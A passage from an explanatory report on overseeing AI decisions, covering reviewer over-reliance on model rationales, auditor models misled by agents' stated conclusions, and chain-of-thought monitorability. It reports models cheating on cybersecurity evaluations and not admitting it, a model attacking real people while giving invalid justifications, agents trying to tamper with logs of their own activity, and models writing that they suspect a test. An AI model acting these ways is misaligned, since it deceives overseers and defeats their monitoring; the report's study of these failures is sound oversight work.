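But checkability can't be the whole explanation, because the study-guide explanations were about the same LSAT questions and helped much less than ChatGPT-5's. Cohen and colleagues also point out that their tasks used different models and explanations of different quality, so their experiments can't isolate one cause.

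Expertise should help when the reader knows something the model doesn't. For the kettle refund, that means remembering the 90-day rule. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier work in which people seemed to supervise more capable models successfully, and finds that their extra knowledge probably contributed. That advantage shrinks as models improve. General expertise in the field may not be enough, since the rationales in the proposal experiment affected experts and students alike.

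Time pressure probably made the rationales harder to use in that experiment. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words for each of five criteria. Reading all of them at 250 words a minute would take four minutes, but the screener had two and a half minutes for both the rationales and the application. Under those conditions, a screener can easily rely on the rationales instead of the application. But the problem can also appear without that time pressure. Marusich and colleagues found more acceptance without more accuracy in a task with no such countdown. No experiment described above varied the time limit to measure its effect.

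The model's error rate matters in two ways. Cohen and colleagues chose hard questions so that the model would be wrong 40% of the time, which gave the students many errors to catch. If the students with ChatGPT-5's explanations had kept and corrected answers at the same rates for a model that was right 95% of the time, they would have scored

`0.95 × 89.2% + 0.05 × 47.5% = 87.1%`

which is worse than the model alone. At those rates, review raises accuracy only if the model is right less than about 81% of the time. Above that, the reviewers' mistaken rejections outnumber the errors they fix. A bank might still want review for a highly accurate model, since wrongly approving a loan and wrongly refusing one have different costs, but it shouldn't assume that the review improves accuracy.

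The rates are also likely to change as errors become rare. The HBS AI Institute describes a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether recruiters make less effort when their AI seems better. He warns that workers with a very good AI risk "falling asleep at the wheel". A loan officer who has approved 50 correct refusals in a row has little reason to read the next one closely, with or without a rationale.

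### Designs that don't need a free-text rationale

Reviewers can get something to check without the model writing an argument. The kettle shop could keep its separate labels for the rule and whether the purchase meets it, but cover every rule in the policy and add a quotation from the complaint for each:

```
{"rules": [
   {"rule": "any reason, 30 days", "quote": "bought 38 days ago", "met": false},
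   {"rule": "defect, 90 days", "quote": "leaks from the base", "met": true}],
 "decision": "REFUSE"}
```

Software can confirm that both quotations appear in the complaint, and the supervisor can see at once that the decision contradicts the second rule. The model must cover every rule because, if it could quote only the evidence for its own decision, it could quote the 38 days accurately and leave out the leak. A similar feature may have helped the LSAT students, who could read about the options the model rejected. None of the experiments above tested quotations, though, so it is unknown how quotations affect reviewers.

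Reviewers can also decide before they see the model's answer. Students in the three-stage puzzle study did this, so they had their own answer to compare with the AI's. When the two conflicted, students with the lowest confidence in their own answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest confidence. But relying on confidence only helps if more confident students are more likely to be right. When the AI was wrong, students ended up with the right answer in only about a third of cases. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first helped.

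Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which reported that designs of this general kind, known as cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance. But a loan officer who decides every application from scratch saves no time, so a bank may want to require this only for a random sample or for the cases where a mistake would be most serious.

Showing probabilities has had mixed results. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies in which people relied on a model less when it expressed uncertainty. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people made better decisions with information about uncertainty than with a prediction alone. But on the LSAT questions, probabilities didn't help, and ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. As with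 Jev's triage decisions, someone has to check the model's calibration before a reviewer can use the probabilities.

Cohen and colleagues also applied a handover threshold, like the one for Jev, to the RAVEN puzzles. They calculated how accurate the answers would have been if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was more than 10 percentage points above the second, and used the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students' own answers. The rates imply that, out of 200 answers, the rule would have restored 23 correct AI answers that students had rejected and undone 5 cases where students had corrected the AI. The calculation used existing responses from 20 students, so the rule still needs to be tested on new ones.

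MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a working screening tool that estimates the probability that a proposal will advance, then labels it "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decide the "To Review" proposals. This saves them from reading every proposal, but they won't catch the tool's confident mistakes unless they also check some proposals labelled "Pass" and "Fail".

Warnings are easier to add than any of these designs. According to Marusich and colleagues, a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues found that a permanent disclaimer about the model's reliability tended to help people rely on the model appropriately when answering LSAT questions. Other measures could reduce over-reliance but made people slower.

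Some designs keep the prose but stop it from always supporting the model's answer. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports that people made more accurate decisions and relied on the model more appropriately when an algorithm chose which LLM-written analyses to show them. They were predicting incomes or whether offenders would commit another crime. Okoone says the researchers who ran the proposal experiment also suggest showing reasons for and against a proposal, but that idea still needs testing.

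An organisation can compare these designs on its own decisions by mixing in cases where it knows the answer, including some that the model gets wrong, and counting all four outcomes in the table above. To reliably detect a difference as large as the one on the LSAT questions, where corrections rose from 27.5% to 47.5%, it would need roughly 90 reviewed errors for each design. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, reaching that number would take about 1,800 ordinary reviews per design, so the organisation would probably have to add past model errors deliberately.

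## Automated auditors that read actions, reports or reasoning

A bank that makes thousands of decisions a day can't have people review them all, so it may use a second model as an auditor. Model auditors are already typical for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The auditor may read a log of the system's actions, the system's report on its own work, or the full chain of thought. In some tests, giving auditors less to read helped them catch more.

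### Tracing a fault through six companies

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain in which six companies handle the same goods, from certifying the raw material to receiving the product at a shop. A language-model agent acts for each company and sees only what that company would see. Each agent files a report that can include an alarm, the type of problem, the step where the fault seems to have started, and a free-text description of the evidence. The agents never see one another's reports.

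Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps, equally often at each. The fault was either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing required record. A separate auditor model had to name the step where the fault entered. It read either the agents' reports and the initial documentation, or the raw documentation of the whole process.

In some episodes, none of the agents, all running GPT-4.1 Mini, had named the right step. The auditor, a mid-sized Qwen model, found it in 60.3% of these episodes when it read the raw documentation but in only 4.1% when it read the reports. Guessing among the five steps would have been right about 20% of the time, so the reports led the auditor toward wrong steps.

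These episodes made up 59.5% of those Arslan sorted by whether the agents had named the right step. Across all episodes with GPT-4.1 Mini, the auditor was right 63.9% of the time when it worked from the documentation and 26.0% when it worked from the reports.

To find the cause, Arslan deleted one clause from each report, of the form "Suspected origin: step 4", and left everything else unchanged.

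| Agents' model | Agents' suggestions | Raw documentation | Full reports | Reports without the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | All wrong | 60.3% | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Included the right step | 76.7% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | All wrong | 69.4% | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Included the right step | 69.1% | 80.6% | 71.6% |

When GPT-4.1 Mini's suggestions were all wrong, deleting the clause recovered 41.2 of the roughly 56 points that the auditor lost by reading reports instead of documentation. The free text named the right step or company in only 4 of 5,864 episodes, so it wasn't revealing the answer. But when the agents had named the right step, deleting the clause lowered the auditor's score by 14.7 points. Correct suggestions helped the auditor, but it had trouble recognizing wrong ones.

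### Why the average hid the effect for Claude

For Claude Haiku's reports, deleting the clause barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy, which went from 63.2% to 63.5%. The clause still had a large effect in both groups of episodes, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The net effect is

`net change = P(wrong) × gain when wrong − P(right) × loss when right`

All of Claude's suggestions were wrong in about 27% of the sorted episodes, so the net change there is 0.27 × 26.7 − 0.73 × 9.0, or less than one point. The break-even share of wrong suggestions is about 25% for Claude, which was close to it, and 26% for GPT-4.1 Mini, which was far above it. When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini attributed the fault to the first step 95% of the time, regardless of where the fault had entered.

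The same formula gives GPT-4.1 Mini a gain of about 19 points, but Arslan reports an overall gain of 9.5. The overall figures seem to cover a different set of episodes, since Claude's overall accuracy from raw documentation, for example, was 63.3%, lower than in either group in the table.

Arslan repeated the test with a software delivery process shared among six vendors. Deleting wrong suggestions produced even larger gains, of 47.7 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 61.1 for Claude, although the Claude figure comes from only 113 episodes. Deleting correct suggestions made no clear difference, apparently because the software records contained enough evidence for the auditor to find the fault without them.

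Stronger auditors had the same weakness. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 5 as the auditor, deleting wrong suggestions raised accuracy by 8.5 to 39.0 points. Once the clause was deleted, GPT-5 found the right step in 28.1% of GPT-4.1 Mini's episodes, compared with 45.2% for the mid-sized Qwen model. An organisation therefore can't assume that a more capable auditor will be more independent.

Arslan doesn't recommend always deleting the clause. A safer design keeps observations and conclusions in separate fields, so the organisation can withhold the conclusions from the auditor and still show them to others. The organisation can also measure how often its agents' suggestions are right on past cases with known answers, and base its decision on that.

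A decision-only agent would make this problem worse if the auditor had only its report. "Suspected origin: step 4" is a structured decision, so the report would still include the field that misled the auditor, but none of the observations. An auditor of such an agent needs the original records.

### Repeating an alarm

Arslan also tested the auditor on episodes with no fault, using a prompt that said a fault might or might not exist. The auditor never alleged a fault in the 7,996 episodes where no agent had raised an alarm. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34.4% of episodes with GPT-4.1 Mini and 62.6% with Claude Haiku.

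For Claude's reports, the auditor alleged a fault in 74.7% of false-alarm episodes but only 40.4% of episodes with a real fault. Its allegations therefore depended more on whether an agent had raised an alarm than on whether anything was wrong.

Stating a conclusion in the auditor's own instructions had a similar effect. An earlier prompt told the auditor that a fault existed, and the auditor accepted that claim in 62.3% of fault-free episodes with silent agents for GPT-4.1 Mini and 83.3% for Claude. Arslan treats those figures as a measure of obedience and draws no conclusion from them about auditing. But the auditor also traced real faults in GPT-4.1 Mini's episodes more accurately with the neutral prompt (38.2%) than with the earlier one (26.0%).

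Both settings were artificial, and Arslan designed the experiment mainly to test a different idea, that shared responsibility discourages agents from raising alarms, and does so more strongly in longer chains. The results didn't support that idea. The clause deletion was a follow-up, but its effect appeared with four auditors and in both settings, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

### When reasoning text can add something

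An agent writes a report for someone else to act on, but it writes a chain of thought mainly to reach an answer. Korbak and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning only indirectly, through its contribution to that answer. An auditor may therefore find things in the reasoning that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to break a rule.

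Arslan compared auditors using mutual information, which here measures how much an auditor's answer reduces uncertainty about where a fault began. Accuracy alone can mislead because an auditor that always blames step 1 would be right 20% of the time but provide no information about the fault's origin. In the supply-chain test, the answers could carry at most about 2.3 bits. The auditor's answers carried 0.065 bits when it read GPT-4.1 Mini's reports and 1.073 bits when it read the raw documentation.

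Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, apply the same measure to reasoning text. They write *X* for the prompt, *Z* for the chain of thought, *O* for the output and *Y* for what the auditor wants to know, such as whether the output breaks a rule. They compare an ideal auditor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with one that reads only the prompt. The difference in accuracy, called the uplift, has an upper limit:

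`0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))`

Here *I(Y; Z | X)* measures how much someone who has read the prompt can still learn about *Y* from the reasoning. If it is zero, the reasoning can't help, and if it is 0.02, the uplift can't exceed √0.04, or 20 percentage points.

Reasoning can shape the output and still be useless to an auditor. Anwar and colleagues divide what it reveals about the output into two parts:

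`I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)`

Suppose the kettle shop's model approves or refuses a refund and also writes a reply to the customer. If its reasoning is entirely about the tone of the reply, that reasoning reveals a lot about the output, but only about the reply. It doesn't help an auditor check whether the refund decision followed the policy.

Most auditors can see the output as well as the prompt. If *Y* depends only on these two, as Anwar and colleagues assume, an ideal auditor with both would learn nothing more from the reasoning. For example, the auditor can tell whether a refusal broke the 90-day rule from the complaint, the policy and the label.

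Reasoning is still useful when the auditor can't judge the output well, as with a long computer program, or has to step in before the output exists. It may also show what the output doesn't, such as whether an approval was based on the shop's policy or on an instruction planted in the complaint.

Real auditors can also fail to use the information available to them. Anwar and colleagues call it an information gap when the auditor misreads the reasoning and wrongly predicts what the model will do, and an elicitation error when the auditor predicts the behaviour correctly but misjudges whether it counts as a violation. They expect elicitation errors to be the larger problem with current models, and cite cases where misleading rationalisations distracted monitors.

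How much the reasoning reveals also depends on the model that writes it, so training can change it. Anwar and colleagues had a model try each problem 16 times and added a bonus to its reward:

```
bonus = log p(output | its own reasoning)
        − log (average of p(output | reasoning) over all 16 attempts)
```

The bonus is high when an attempt's output is much more likely given its own reasoning than given the reasoning from other attempts. It doesn't require labeled violations. Anwar and colleagues report that the bonus kept the reasoning useful to a monitor on mathematics and coding tasks where the model could take an improper shortcut. In principle, a model could earn the bonus by copying its output into its reasoning, but they didn't see this happen.

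### Reading reasoning compared with reading actions

Automated auditors that read a model's reasoning have outperformed those that read only its actions in several tests. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports this result across a broad set of evaluations in practical settings. Frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor, so GPT-6 Astra's shorter chains are a concern for auditors.

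The OpenAI researchers also argue that a monitor usually doesn't need faithful reasoning. It needs to predict something specific, such as whether the agent will cause harm, and an incomplete account may be enough for that. A single sentence about getting around a test could lead an investigator to the right part of the log, even if the rest of the reasoning omits most of what influenced the model. A rejected borrower, by contrast, needs an accurate reason and can't use a clue the way an investigator can.

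According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent. A result for one pair of models may therefore not hold for another, even if the monitor receives the same evidence.

### A monitor that missed more after reading the reasoning

AISI found a case in which reading a model's reasoning seemed to make an automated auditor miss more violations. In a security simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19% of the records with violations when it read only the action log, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. These figures come from *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine *Exame*.

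Exame notes that OpenAI's system card for the model doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If both conditions used the same records, miss rates that round to 19% and 51% require at least 37 records. Even with only 37, the difference between 7 misses and 19 would be statistically significant, unless many of the records came from nearly identical runs.

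But the monitor may have become less likely to flag anything, rather than worse at recognising violations. Exame doesn't report a false-alarm rate, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The result also comes from two models in the same family, which may have similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, and AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A monitor from another company might have done better or worse.

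One possible cause is that the reasoning contained convincing excuses. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task during an AISI cyber evaluation. In simulated versions of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for that belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, since a monitor that accepts them may treat the attack as harmless. They found similar results with models from other companies, but these results don't show that excuses caused the 51%.

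An organisation can limit this risk by running its auditor twice, once on the actions alone and once with the reasoning added, and investigating any case that either run flags. Together, the two runs can't miss more violations than the action-only run. At AISI's rates, they would miss at most 19%, and about 10% if their errors were independent, which they probably wouldn't be. This approach would also produce more false alarms, because a mistaken flag from either run would start an investigation.

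### Cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention

An auditor that reads a model's reasoning can also miss a violation because the reasoning leaves it out. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). AISI defines cheating as breaking a stated rule or reaching the goal by a shortcut that the task doesn't allow. For example, some models looked up answers online, and others guessed.

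The models often didn't reason about cheating in their chain of thought, and some wrote almost nothing about the step where they cheated. An auditor therefore can't treat the absence of a suspicious sentence as evidence that a model followed the rules. In other cases, the model reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

Asking the models afterwards was also a weak check, because they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI's result is a good reason not to use a model's after-the-fact rationale for its conduct as the main test of whether a violation occurred.

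More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI attributes the differences in cheating rates mainly to how developers trained the models. For now, AISI combines manual review with a model-based monitor. Looking up an answer online leaves a trace in a complete log even if the model doesn't mention it, but guessing may leave none. To detect a guess, an auditor has to check whether the model did any work that could support its answer.

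### AISI's findings in December 2026

In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might change. They expected the conditions that make oversight possible to erode without intervention. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues followed up with results from AISI's pre-release model tests. They report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

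One test measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any working, rating difficulty by how long a strong competition student would take. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings. The previous best was about 6 minutes.

As with OpenAI's findings on unwritten reasoning, this helps a business that needs only a label but leaves an auditor less to read. Recent models are also better at changing or omitting parts of their written reasoning, although AISI saw this in tests where models were explicitly asked to do so and gives no figures for ordinary use.

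Many models also write that they may be in a test. Claude Mythos 5.2 wrote this in 96% of its runs in one AISI test before release. Exame reports that in November OpenAI found such suspicions far more often in one test than in real coding sessions. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about ordinary use if the model suspects it is being tested. The reasoning helps an auditor here because a bare label would not reveal the suspicion. But the figures count only the suspicions that models wrote down.

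Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents also tried to tamper with records of their own activity. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found no evidence that they had successfully altered it. The attempts are a good reason to keep action logs where the agent can't edit them.

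Changes in how developers build models could make auditing harder. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, addresses designs in which a model passes information from one step to the next, or to another agent, as internal numbers instead of text. Even a complete transcript could then omit much of the computation. Redwood wants companies to publish evidence of how monitorability varies with a model's architecture and training.

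AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Refund and triage decisions often require little reasoning, so an auditor has less reason to expect the text to reveal a problem than in a task that takes an agent several hours.
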